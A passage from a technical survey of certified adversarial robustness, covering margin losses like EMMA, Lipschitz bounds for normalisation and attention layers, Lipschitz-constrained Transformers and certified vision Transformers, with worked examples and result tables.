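F_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (F_i + ε·K_ji).

K_ji is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference F_j − F_i, computed using the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. Training uses cross-entropy on all C + 1 outputs, and a prediction is certified when ⊥ does not have the largest output. For the image with margin 0.15, let the two logits be 0.15 and 0, and let K_ji be √2. Then F_⊥ is 0.20, which is larger than both logits, so the image remains uncertified.

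The maximum makes ⊥ depend on a single competing class, the runner-up. Hu, Zou and colleagues found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) that the runner-up often changes during training when there are many classes. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, more than 30% of the training images had a different runner-up from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. When the runner-up changes, pushing the new class's boundary away from an image can undo earlier progress on another boundary.

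Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), gives every rival its own offset. It first computes the radius already certified against rival i, κ_i = (F_y − F_i)/K_yi, and limits it to the range from 0 to ε. With ε_i for the result, the loss is

−log( e^(F_y) / Σ_i e^(F_i + ε_i·K_yi) ),

where the term for the correct class has no offset. For the image with margin 0.15, κ is 0.106, so the offset is 0.106 · √2 = 0.15 and the rival's adjusted logit exactly ties with the correct one. Every rival without a certificate that the correct class already beats gets such a tie, so training pushes all these boundaries back together. If a rival is ahead, its offset is zero and the loss first works on correcting the mistake. Gradient descent has to treat ε_i as a constant, because otherwise F_i would cancel out of the tied term.

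Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried a fixed offset of ε·K_yi. It constrained the network more strongly, so they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius to avoid underfitting, and the results were worse overall. On their 12-block network, replacing GloRo's TRADES loss, which balances clean and robust accuracy, with EMMA raised CRA from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 54.2%, so EMMA partly traded clean accuracy for CRA.

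Lai and colleagues introduced the logit annealing loss with the BRO layer in 2025. According to Brau and colleagues, it damps the margin term for images whose margin is already comfortably above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the others. EMMA's cap on ε_i has a similar but weaker effect, because the cross-entropy loss still falls as the margin grows past the cap.

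### The dispute over a constant of 1

Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, argue that forcing the constant down makes decision boundaries too smooth and costs both clean accuracy and CRA. Their calibrated loss divides the network's output by its current bound K. For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a single score F, it is

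log(1 + exp((ε − yF/K)/σ)), with σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The chosen probability p sets how much slack the loss gives points on the wrong side of the margin. A small penalty on K² keeps the bound from growing without limit.

But F/K has a Lipschitz bound of 1 whatever the value of K, so the formula is the loss with an offset and a temperature, applied to a 1-Lipschitz function. The larger constant that Losch and colleagues emphasise is that of the network and the loss function together, and it equals 1/σ, the reciprocal of the temperature.

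Their results support this reading. On CIFAR-10, two of their networks had bounds of 709 and 72 on the logits, but the same combined constant of 11.6 and almost the same CRA (61.3% and 61.4%). Varying the penalty on K² changed the logits' bound by orders of magnitude but barely affected CRA over a wide range. In the table below, arrows point from results with the original loss to results with the calibrated one. The last column divides the proven bound by the steepest slope that a search found, so the true looseness is at most this ratio.

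| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Looseness, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% → 77.6% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 1.41 → 1.25 |
| GloRo, 10 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 39.5% → 39.8% | 23.9% → 25.9% | 1.89 → 1.56 |
| SOC, 20 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 31.7% → 32.6% | 21.0% → 26.0% | 1.23 → 1.19 |
| CPL, 85 layers, CIFAR-10 | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 1.28 → 1.25 |
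| SLL, 85 layers, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 1.14 → 1.14 |

The SLL network did not improve, and Losch and colleagues explain that its original loss already had an offset and a temperature. In the other networks with 1-Lipschitz layers, they also removed the normalisation of the last layer, which they say helped slightly, so the change of loss may not account for all of the improvement there.

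Adding a temperature to GloRo's loss had almost no effect, because GloRo's weights can grow or shrink to cancel any fixed factor. The temperature controls the trade-off only if the bound is fixed or the loss divides by the bound. For networks like GloRo, the calibrated loss adds this division, using the current bound at every training step.

A two-dimensional test by Losch and colleagues makes the case against a Lipschitz constant of 1 look stronger than it is. They generated two interleaved half-moons of points with a gap of 0.3 between the classes. The calibrated loss certified every training point at a radius of 0.15, while no 1-Lipschitz SOC network exceeded 90%. But the signed distance to the ideal boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score that also certifies every point. In the SOC networks, the difference between the two logits could change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so a point 0.15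 from the boundary had a margin of at most 0.3. Softmax at temperature 1 turns that margin into a probability of at most 0.57, so the loss could be only slightly lower there than on the boundary.

*LiST* chooses the scale automatically. After each epoch, it uses held-out images to find the temperature T that best calibrates the network, meaning that its predicted probabilities match its actual accuracy as closely as possible. It then replaces L by L/T and spreads the new bound evenly over the layers. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its bound shrinks. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to a bound of about 35.

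Chiron and colleagues treat the bound and the temperature as interchangeable scales on the logits, but they show that rescaling a trained network does not have the same effect as training it at the right scale. The network trained with a bound of 1 was best calibrated when its logits were multiplied by only about 1.85, whereas among networks trained at fixed bounds, the best calibrated had a bound of 32.

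Calibration selects a bound that works poorly for certification. Without an offset, LiST reached 86.6% clean accuracy but only 34.5% CRA (another table in the paper gives about 26% for the same setting, without explanation). With an offset of 3, it reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 63.1% CRA. A fixed bound of 4 with no offset gave about as good a compromise, at 78.2% and 62.1%. LiST clearly improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 1.2 percentage points, from 13.5 with the fixed bound.

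### Penalising a computed bound

GloRo and EMMA include the Lipschitz bound in the loss, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by lowering the bound as well as by raising the margins. This tightens the bound, because training can reduce a layer's large norm with little effect on the network's output if the next layer greatly shrinks the direction that layer stretches. For example, replacing diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) with two identity matrices lowers the product bound from 100 to 1 without changing the function.

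The GloRo networks in the table above have a looseness of at most 1.41 and 1.89, close to the 1.42 that Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for their MNIST network. Dividing the margins by the bound during training tightens the bound further, because stretching that raises the bound without increasing the margins then reduces every normalised margin. Networks with built-in constraints have even tighter bounds, including those with 20 or 85 layers. Their bound is fixed, so training can increase the margins only by using more of the slope the bound permits.

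A penalty cannot remove looseness that comes from how the bound is calculated. For example, the sum rule for residual blocks never gives a bound below 1. LiResNet, the architecture that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced with EMMA, therefore uses a single convolution as the branch and places the activation after the addition. The sum x + Conv(x) is then a convolution, with 1 added at the centre of the kernel for each channel, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. If the branch computes −x/2, this gives 0.5, whereas the sum rule gives 1.5. With 12 blocks and the same loss on CIFAR-10, LiResNet reached a CRA of 66.3%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary residual blocks.

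Penalties also take less computation than orthogonal layers. Losch and colleagues, following GloRo, ran five rounds of power iteration per forward pass, reused the vectors from the previous pass, and ran the iteration to convergence once after each epoch. Hu, Zou and colleagues report that BCOP, Cayley and SOC layers did not easily fit into memory for 224 × 224 images. With penalties, however, the certificate depends on computing the norms correctly after training, and the reference certifier for GloRo had exploitable flaws.

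In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced the layers of their largest CIFAR-10 network with SLL layers, and CRA dropped from 66.9% to 59.5%. They concluded that penalising the bound worked better than building it into the layers. In Lai and colleagues' 2025 comparison, however, SLL was only 1.3 points behind the penalised convolution, and BRO slightly outperformed it.

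## Normalisation and attention layers

The certified networks described so far consist mainly of linear maps, activations and additions. Most other modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal, and Transformers contain attention layers, which mix parts of the input using weights that depend on the input. Normalisation can raise the product bound enormously, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

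### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, it uses fixed estimates of the mean μ and variance v instead, so a value z in the channel becomes

γ · (z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. Each channel is simply multiplied by γ/√(v + ε) and shifted. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors in absolute value.

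We can fold the normalisation factors into the weights of the preceding linear layer, which usually tightens the bound. Suppose that layer has weight matrix diag(1, 0.01) and normalisation multiplies the two channels by 1 and 100. Bounding the layers separately gives a bound of 100, but the folded matrix is the identity, which has norm 1.

The folded norm can still be large, because normalisation undoes limits on the size of the weights. In a wide Gaussian layer, spectral normalisation halves a typical signal and batch normalisation with γ = 1 doubles it again, so the folded layer has norm 2 again. Batch normalisation scales up channels that hardly vary on the training images much more, by a factor of about 95 for a standard deviation of 0.01 and 316 for a variance of zero. The layer really is this steep if some other input activates the channel.

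Batch normalisation also causes difficulty during training, because its scaling factors change with every batch and the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Certified networks therefore usually omit it and use layers that preserve the signal's norm.

### Layer and RMS normalisation

A Transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, for example one for each patch of an image. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance of the entries within each token, so its scaling factor depends on the input even at test time. For a token x with D entries, let y be x minus its mean, and let

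s = √(‖y‖₂²/D + ε).

Without the learned γ and β, layer normalisation outputs y/s, where y is the input minus its mean and s = √(variance + ε). A small change perpendicular to y leaves s unchanged to first order, so the layer multiplies it by 1/s. A small change along y also changes s, so the layer multiplies it by only ε/s³, which is at most 1/s. Subtracting the mean cannot increase distances, so the layer multiplies small input changes by at most 1/√ε, and it reaches this maximum when the variance is zero.

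RMS normalisation divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The same calculation gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/√ε, reached when the mean square is zero. This is 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. For both layers, the learned scale multiplies the constant by at most the largest |γ|.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) states that layer normalisation is Lipschitz, while *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states that it is not. These claims are compatible because the formula in *LipsFormer* leaves out ε, so its slope is unbounded as the variance approaches zero.

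Most current Transformers normalise at the start of each residual branch, computing x + f(norm(x)). A model with 24 layers has 48 such sub-blocks, alternating between attention and small feed-forward networks. If every f has Lipschitz constant 1 and norm has constant 316, the residual rule gives a bound of 1 + 316 = 317 per sub-block and about 10¹²⁰ for the model. The original arrangement, norm(x + f(x)), gives 316 × (1 + 1) = 632 per sub-block and about 10¹³⁴ for the model.

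For some networks, the figure of 10¹²⁰ is exact. If every f is the identity, a token with equal entries passes through all 48 sub-blocks unchanged, and every normalisation has its maximum gain there. But this slope holds only over tiny distances, because the gain drops once the perturbation has grown to about √ε, or 0.003, per entry. A normalised token is never longer than √D, so a perturbation can change each branch's output by at most 2√D. With D = 768, the 48 branches together add at most about 2,660 to the perturbation's original length. If the tokens had a standard deviation of 1 throughout, each normalisation would have a gain of about 1, and the residual rule would give only 2⁴⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁴. Most of the pessimism in this example therefore comes from using a global constant.

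Raising ε to 1 would lower the Lipschitz constant to 1, but the layer would then barely rescale tokens whose standard deviation is well below 1. Qi and colleagues' alternative, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, then multiplies the result by D/(D − 1). Ignoring the learned scale, its constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.0013 for D = 768. Forty-eight of these layers multiply the bound by 1.06, and dropping the factor D/(D − 1) would remove this increase.

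Qi and colleagues designed *LipsFormer* for stable training rather than certification. On ImageNet, their small model reached 81.6% accuracy with CenterNorm and 80.3% without normalisation, while training with layer normalisation did not converge. None of these runs used the learning-rate warmup that is usual in Transformer training. However, CenterNorm does not limit the length of a token, which is a drawback for the layers that follow it.

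### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

An attention layer uses three learned matrices to turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the inner product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax converts the scores for token i into weights P_ij that add up to 1, and the i-th output is the weighted average of the values.

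Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, so it is not the problem. Its Jacobian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of output probabilities. For a vector v of score changes, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v is the variance of the entries of v under p. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and numbers within an interval of width w have a variance of at most w²/4, so the Jacobian's norm is at most 1/2. It reaches 1/2 when two tokens each have probability 1/2. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the constant as 1.

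The trouble comes from multiplying tokens with each other. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, t and −t, and all learned weights in the layer are 1. The first token's scores, which are its products with all three tokens, are all 0. Each of its attention weights is therefore 1/3, and the first output is the average of the tokens, 0.

If the first token moves to a small number h, its scores for the other two become ht and −ht, and the weights shift towards t. Kim and colleagues show that the rate of change of the first output is the token's own weight plus the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. Here that is

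1/3 + 2t²/3 = (2t² + 1)/3.

The rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. For t = 100, changing the first token from 0 to 0.05 changes the output from 0 to about 99. Kim and colleagues extend the proof to tokens of any dimension, several attention heads and every ℓp norm. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not bound the rate.

### Bounds for tokens of limited length

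The example needs ever longer tokens. If every token has length at most R, attention has a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove the bound

√3 · ‖W_V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

for n tokens, where W_V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices with the scaling of the scores. The bound grows as √n with sequence length and as R² for large R. The distances are Euclidean lengths over the whole sequence.

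Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a slightly smaller bound,

‖W_V‖₂ · √n · (1 + 2R²‖A‖₂).

It adds up three effects of a change in the tokens:

- The values change. If all n tokens put their full weight on one token, moving it by δ moves every output by δ, so the total change is √n·δ.
- The keys change, which can affect the scores of every token. This contributes √n·R²‖A‖₂.
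- The queries change. Yudin and colleagues use the same term again, but each query affects only its own output, so R²‖A‖₂ without the √n would be enough.

For 196 tokens of length at most 10 and matrices of norm 1, Castin and colleagues' formula gives a Lipschitz bound of 4,853, and Yudin and colleagues' formula gives 2,814. Removing the unnecessary √n from Yudin and colleagues' formula lowers its bound to 1,514.

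The √n growth occurs up to a sequence length that depends strongly on R. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as n ≤ 1 + exp(2R²g). Here g is the larger of −λ_min and λ_max/8, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest real eigenvalues of A. If A is the identity, the limit is 2 tokens for R = 1 and about 519 for R = 5.

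For long sequences, another bound does not depend on n at all. It treats the sequence as a distribution of tokens, and Meyer and colleagues credit it to Geshkovski and colleagues (2023):

‖W_V‖₂ · (1 + 3‖A‖₂R²) · exp(2‖A‖₂R²).

With R = 1 and matrices of norm 1, this bound is 29.6, which is below Yudin and colleagues' 3√n for sequences longer than 97 tokens. With R = 5, it is 4 × 10²³. Castin and colleagues prove that any bound that holds at every sequence length must grow exponentially in R².

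Such steep points are rare when the tokens are long. For fixed n and very large R, Castin and colleagues show that the local constant is at most of order √n, regardless of R, except in a set of configurations with zero volume. The tokens 0, 100 and −100 are an exception because the first token gives the other two equal weight. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 puts almost all the weight on one token and reduces the rate of change of the first output with respect to the first token from 6,667 to 0.46.

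Castin and colleagues also measured local constants in attention layers of two language models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, the constants grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the sequence length, so they roughly doubled when the sequence was 16 times as long. On inputs built to make the layers as sensitive as possible, the constants grew as √n, so the same increase in length quadrupled them. Similar bounds hold for the masked attention used in GPT-2, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

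Normalisation limits token length, as these bounds require. After RMS normalisation with γ = 1, a token of dimension 768 has length at most √768, about 27.7. Normalisation followed by attention therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but the product bound on that constant includes the normalisation's factor of 1/√ε.

### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds for a ball assume the worst possible attention weights. For a given input, we can compute the actual weights. Yudin and colleagues prove that the slope of an attention head at the token matrix X is at most

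‖W_V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2‖X‖₂²‖A‖₂ · maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖₂),

where pᵢ is the i-th row of the weight matrix P. The last factor is the largest slope of the softmax. It is zero if every token attends to a single token, and 1/n if the weights are uniform. Because ‖X‖₂² is at most nR², uniform attention gives at most ‖W_V‖₂(1 + 2R²‖A‖₂) at any sequence length. If a token splits its attention evenly between two others, the softmax slope is 1/2 and the bound can grow in proportion to n, which is faster than the bounds for a ball.

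They also bound the softmax slope by p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎), where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two largest weights. On ViT-L, a large image Transformer, this formula had a mean relative error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier formula, 2p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎). Using the largest weight alone overestimated the slope about twentyfold. These errors are for the softmax slope only. The complete bound was lower than earlier ones across the heads and layers of ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet images with 196 tokens each, but that comparison does not show how close the bound is to the true constant.

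As a direct check, for the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with all weights in the layer set to 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual slope of the layer at these tokens | 67 |
| Yudin and colleagues, using the attention weights | 134 |
| Yudin and colleagues, any three tokens with R = 10 | 348 |
| Castin and colleagues, any three tokens with R = 10 | 625 |

The bound that uses the attention weights is twice the true slope here because it includes the effect of changing keys, which is negligible for these tokens.

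A certificate needs a bound that holds throughout the neighbourhood, and attention weights can change quickly within it. At the tokens 0.1, 100 and −100, the first output's rate of change is 0.46, but changing the first token from 0.1 to 0 raises it to 6,667. A valid local bound must therefore also limit how far the weights can move, for example by bounding the range of every score.

Yudin and colleagues used their formula as a training penalty, which lowered the slope of the whole model. On CIFAR-100, one version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.1% to 3.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Accuracy under attack therefore remained very low, and these results are empirical, not certified.

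### Attention with a finite global constant

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which replaces the inner product in the score with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example with tokens 0, t and −t, the first token's scores become 0, −t² and −t². As t grows, the weights on the distant tokens shrink exponentially, faster than the tokens' variance grows. The first output's rate of change with respect to the first token never exceeds about 1.65.

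The Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be finite only when queries and keys use the same matrix. A token's query then equals its own key, so no distant token can score higher than the token itself. The proof also requires the layer to multiply the values by an additional matrix.

The proven bound still grows with sequence length, as ln n in ℓ∞ and as √n·ln n in ℓ2. The logarithm appears because many distant tokens can together outweigh a nearby one. The total weight of n tokens at distance t is comparable to that of the token itself when e^(t²) is about n, and their variance is then about ln n. For one-dimensional tokens and weights of 1, the ℓ2 bound is 189 for 196 tokens and 501 for 784.

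Kim and colleagues checked the ℓ∞ bound by searching inputs of 100 to 1,000 one-dimensional tokens for those where the attention layer is steepest. They interpret the results as evidence that the bound grows at the right rate. The test does not cover the ℓ2 bound or tokens of realistic dimension.

Scaled cosine attention, used in *LipsFormer*, divides each query, key and value by its norm, with an ε under the square root as in layer normalisation. The scores are then the cosines of the angles between queries and keys, multiplied by a factor τ, and a second factor ν multiplies the output. Tokens with large norms no longer produce large scores, but the bound again contains 1/√ε, and the published ℓ2 bound grows as n², where n is the number of tokens. With 196 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵, τ = ν = 1 and weight matrices of norm 1, the ℓ2 bound is about 2.4 × 10⁷.

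Most of this growth comes from the proof. The normalised vectors have length at most 1, so the argument for tokens in a ball applies with R = 1. Adding the effects of values, keys and queries gives

(ν/√ε) · (√n·‖W_V‖₂ + τ√n·‖W_K‖₂ + τ‖W_Q‖₂),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. For the same example this is about 9,200, roughly 2,700 times lower than the published bound. It grows only as √n, and 316 of the remaining factor comes from ε.

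In Qi and colleagues' small ImageNet model, cosine attention reached 81.6% accuracy and L2 attention 81.3%, while training with dot-product attention diverged. They did not compute certificates for any of the three versions.

A third approach keeps the inner products but divides the scores by a quantity that grows with the tokens. According to Castin and colleagues, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) choose this quantity to make the layer Lipschitz. The choice of divisor also determines whether the Lipschitz constant grows with sequence length.

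Suppose all weights in the layer are 1. Dividing every inner product by the square of the largest token norm keeps the scores between −1 and 1. But changing the token with the largest norm changes the scores of all n tokens, so the layer's Lipschitz constant can still grow as √n. Dividing instead by the largest token norm times the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence keeps the constant below 7 for any n, a bound obtained by adding the effects of the values, keys, queries and divisor.

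This second choice makes it difficult for a token to attend much more to one token than to the others. If all token vectors have the same length, the scores lie between −1/√n and 1/√n. With n = 196 tokens, the largest attention weight in a row is at most 1.15 times the smallest, so the layer nearly averages all tokens. Multiplying the scores by a learned factor can restore the differences, but it also raises the Lipschitz bound.

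## Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound

If every layer of a Transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant, the product of those constants bounds the whole network's, but over dozens of layers that product can be enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tests how small the bound can stay if training limits the norm of every weight matrix at every step. The closest earlier model, LipsFormer (Qi and colleagues), constrains its weight matrices only at the start of training.

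### Keeping the weights below a limit

Newhouse and colleagues measure the size of a token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the size of a sequence by its largest token RMS. The corresponding operator norm of a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs is its spectral norm times √(d_in/d_out).

The main tool is Muon, an optimiser that sets all singular values of each update to about 1 and then multiplies the update by the learning rate η. One step can therefore raise the norm of a weight matrix by at most η. Ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, then strictly limits the norm. If the norm is w, growth and decay balance when w(1 − λη) + η = w, which gives w = 1/λ, so a norm that starts below 1/λ never exceeds it. AdamW, the usual optimiser for Transformers, has no such limit on the norm of its updates.

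Newhouse and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing a limit on singular values directly. Their soft cap applies x − αx³ to every singular value, then x + αx³ to the result. Like the Björck–Bowie iteration, it needs only matrix products. It hardly changes the small singular values, unlike spectral normalisation. With a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a step can raise a singular value to 1.1. With α = 0.159, the soft cap brings it back to 1 and lowers a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.498, while spectral normalisation would lower the latter to 0.455.

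A third method, the spectral hammer, resets only the largest singular value to the limit. This suits AdamW, whose updates are concentrated in a few directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds if several singular values grow at once. With Muon, the norms exceeded their target.

Across 1,600 small CIFAR-10 networks and 800 small Transformers, training with Muon gave lower losses and smaller Lipschitz bounds than training with AdamW. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation and two kinds of capping gave smaller bounds than Muon with weight decay, and came within one percentage point of its accuracy.

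Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with about 45% clean accuracy each. One, trained with Muon and the soft cap, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under large perturbations. Because the optimiser and the constraint both differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also does not measure how loose either bound is.

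The RMS units make these bounds look larger than the ℓ2 bounds of other classifiers. With 3,072 inputs and 10 logits, the equivalent ℓ2 bounds are 0.87 and 435. Certifying the usual radius of 36/255 would require a logit margin of 0.17 in the first network and 87 in the second. Newhouse and colleagues did not report certified robust accuracy (CRA).

### From matrix norms to a bound for the model

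Their Transformers have no normalisation layers. To limit the effect of depth, each residual connection computes a weighted average,

(1 − α)x + α · block(x),

where α is 1 divided by the number of residual connections. If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, and the bound does not grow with depth. A block with constant K contributes a factor of at most 1 + α(K − 1).

The attention layers divide their scores by the dimension d of the queries instead of √d. In the largest-token norm, averaging the values cannot increase a change in them, and the effect of changed attention weights depends on the lengths of the queries, keys and values. Suppose every token entering the layer has RMS at most a, and w_Q, w_K, w_V and w_O are the norms of the query, key, value and output matrices. Combining the steps of the proof bounds the constant of an attention block by

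⅓ · w_O · (w_Q + w_K + w_V) · max(1, w_V · max(w_Q, w_K) · a²).

The factor ⅓ is built into the layer. If all norms and a are at most 1, the bound is 1. Sequence length does not appear in the bound because the norm takes the maximum over tokens instead of the sum.

A feed-forward block divides GELU by its Lipschitz constant, 1.1289, so the block contributes the product of its two matrix norms to the bound. The published formula divides the block's bound by 1.1289 again. This seems to be a mistake, but over 12 blocks it lowers the result by a factor of at most 4.3.

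The attention bound still needs a value for a. Embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, start with RMS at most 1. The algorithm then uses the matrix norms to compute how much each block in turn could lengthen a token.

### Accuracy at each bound

On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, a three-layer Transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their lowest loss, 1.20, came with a bound of about 6.

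The results were very different for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The baseline came from a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, so others had already tuned it extensively. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Limit on each norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
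| Contest baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

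Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. The modified architecture diverged without weight constraints, so the constraints did replace normalisation in keeping training stable.

The figure for LipsFormer comes from Newhouse and colleagues' adaptation of it to text. They had to set the ε in its cosine attention to 10⁻⁶, because the official code uses zero, which may rule out a finite bound. They also replaced the number of tokens in Qi and colleagues' theorem with 128, the dimension of an attention head. For sequences longer than 128 tokens, the theorem would give a higher bound.

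### Where the exponent comes from

The bound is so large because the constant for each attention block depends on a², where a is the limit on token RMS, and a grows with depth. The network has 12 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks, so α is 1/24. If every matrix has norm 16, an attention block has a constant of at most 65,536a². Each attention block can raise a by a factor of 4.5, and each feed-forward block by a factor of 10.4, so a grows from 1 at the embeddings to about 10²⁰ at the end of the network.

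| Source | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|
| Growing limit on token length, squared in each attention block | 10²²¹ |
| Norms of the attention matrices | 10⁴¹ |
| Feed-forward blocks | 10¹² |
| Total | 10²⁷⁴ |

The total is somewhat above the reported 10²⁶⁴, perhaps because some matrices stayed below the limit. For a limit of 8, the same calculation gives 10¹³⁷, close to the reported 10¹³⁴.

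The exponent also rises faster than depth because the limit on token length grows. With twice as many blocks and α halved to match, the same calculation gives about 10⁷⁵⁴. Small errors in the norms also change the bound substantially. Newhouse and colleagues used only two rounds of power iteration for spectral normalisation, and the weights exceeded their limit by around 10%. If all norms were 17.6 instead of 16, the bound would be 10²⁹⁶.

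With a limit of 1, none of this growth occurs. Most of the bound of 10 then comes from the last step, which multiplies the logits by 8.

### What the small activations show

On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160. The proof allows for tokens with an RMS of 10²⁰, so its worst case is far from what happens on ordinary text. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound may be loose.

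It does not prove a smaller constant, because another text might produce larger activations and a function with small outputs can still be steep. Even if a proof limited every token entering an attention block to an RMS of 160, the same formulas would give a constant of about 10¹⁰⁶. Removing the remaining looseness would require a method that accounts for how neighbouring layers interact.

The contrast with the baseline's 148,480 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because large activations in the baseline need not mean high sensitivity. The baseline squares the output of ReLU, so an input of about 385 is enough to produce that value, and its normalisation layers rescale large tokens before the next block.

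*BlockCert* (2025) extracts and certifies individual blocks of trained Transformers, and needs Lipschitz constants to combine the blocks' errors. It assumes the 1-Lipschitz property because it could not prove it for real models in a useful norm. It certifies local ℓ2 bounds only for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model.

### Vision Transformers with certificates

Image classifiers have fixed-size inputs and few classes, which makes certification easier, but Qi and colleagues reported no certified accuracy for their image model, LipsFormer. They replaced attention and normalisation, weighted the residual branches, and normalised the initial weights.

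CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023) aims to produce robustness certificates. It starts from an ImageNet-pretrained Transformer with L2 attention and alternates between a step that reduces the norms of the weights and a step that restores accuracy. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) compares CertViT's published results with those of its own model, LipShiFT, which has no attention. Like LipNeXt, LipShiFT moves information between positions by shifting some of the channels. It also uses CenterNorm, MinMax activations and the EMMA loss.

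The table gives clean accuracy followed by CRA at 36/255. CHORD LiResNet is a convolutional network with as many parameters as LipShiFT.

| Model | Mixing between positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LipShiFT, extra images | Shifts | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | – |
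| CHORD LiResNet, extra images | Convolutions | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

CertViT classifies images about as well as LipShiFT but can certify far fewer of them, especially on the datasets with more classes. LipShiFT's bounds seem fairly tight by comparison. When trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images, LipShiFT had 65.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 1.8 points above its certified robust accuracy (CRA) at the same radius. Its Lipschitz bound was 192, so certifying an image required a margin of at least 38.

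Some of LipShiFT's certificates may be invalid. Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound at test time by one minus the dropout rate. In PyTorch, the library they used, dropout does nothing at test time, so it cannot lower the Lipschitz constant of the network being certified. In one of their experiments, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified robust accuracy, which they attribute to this factor.

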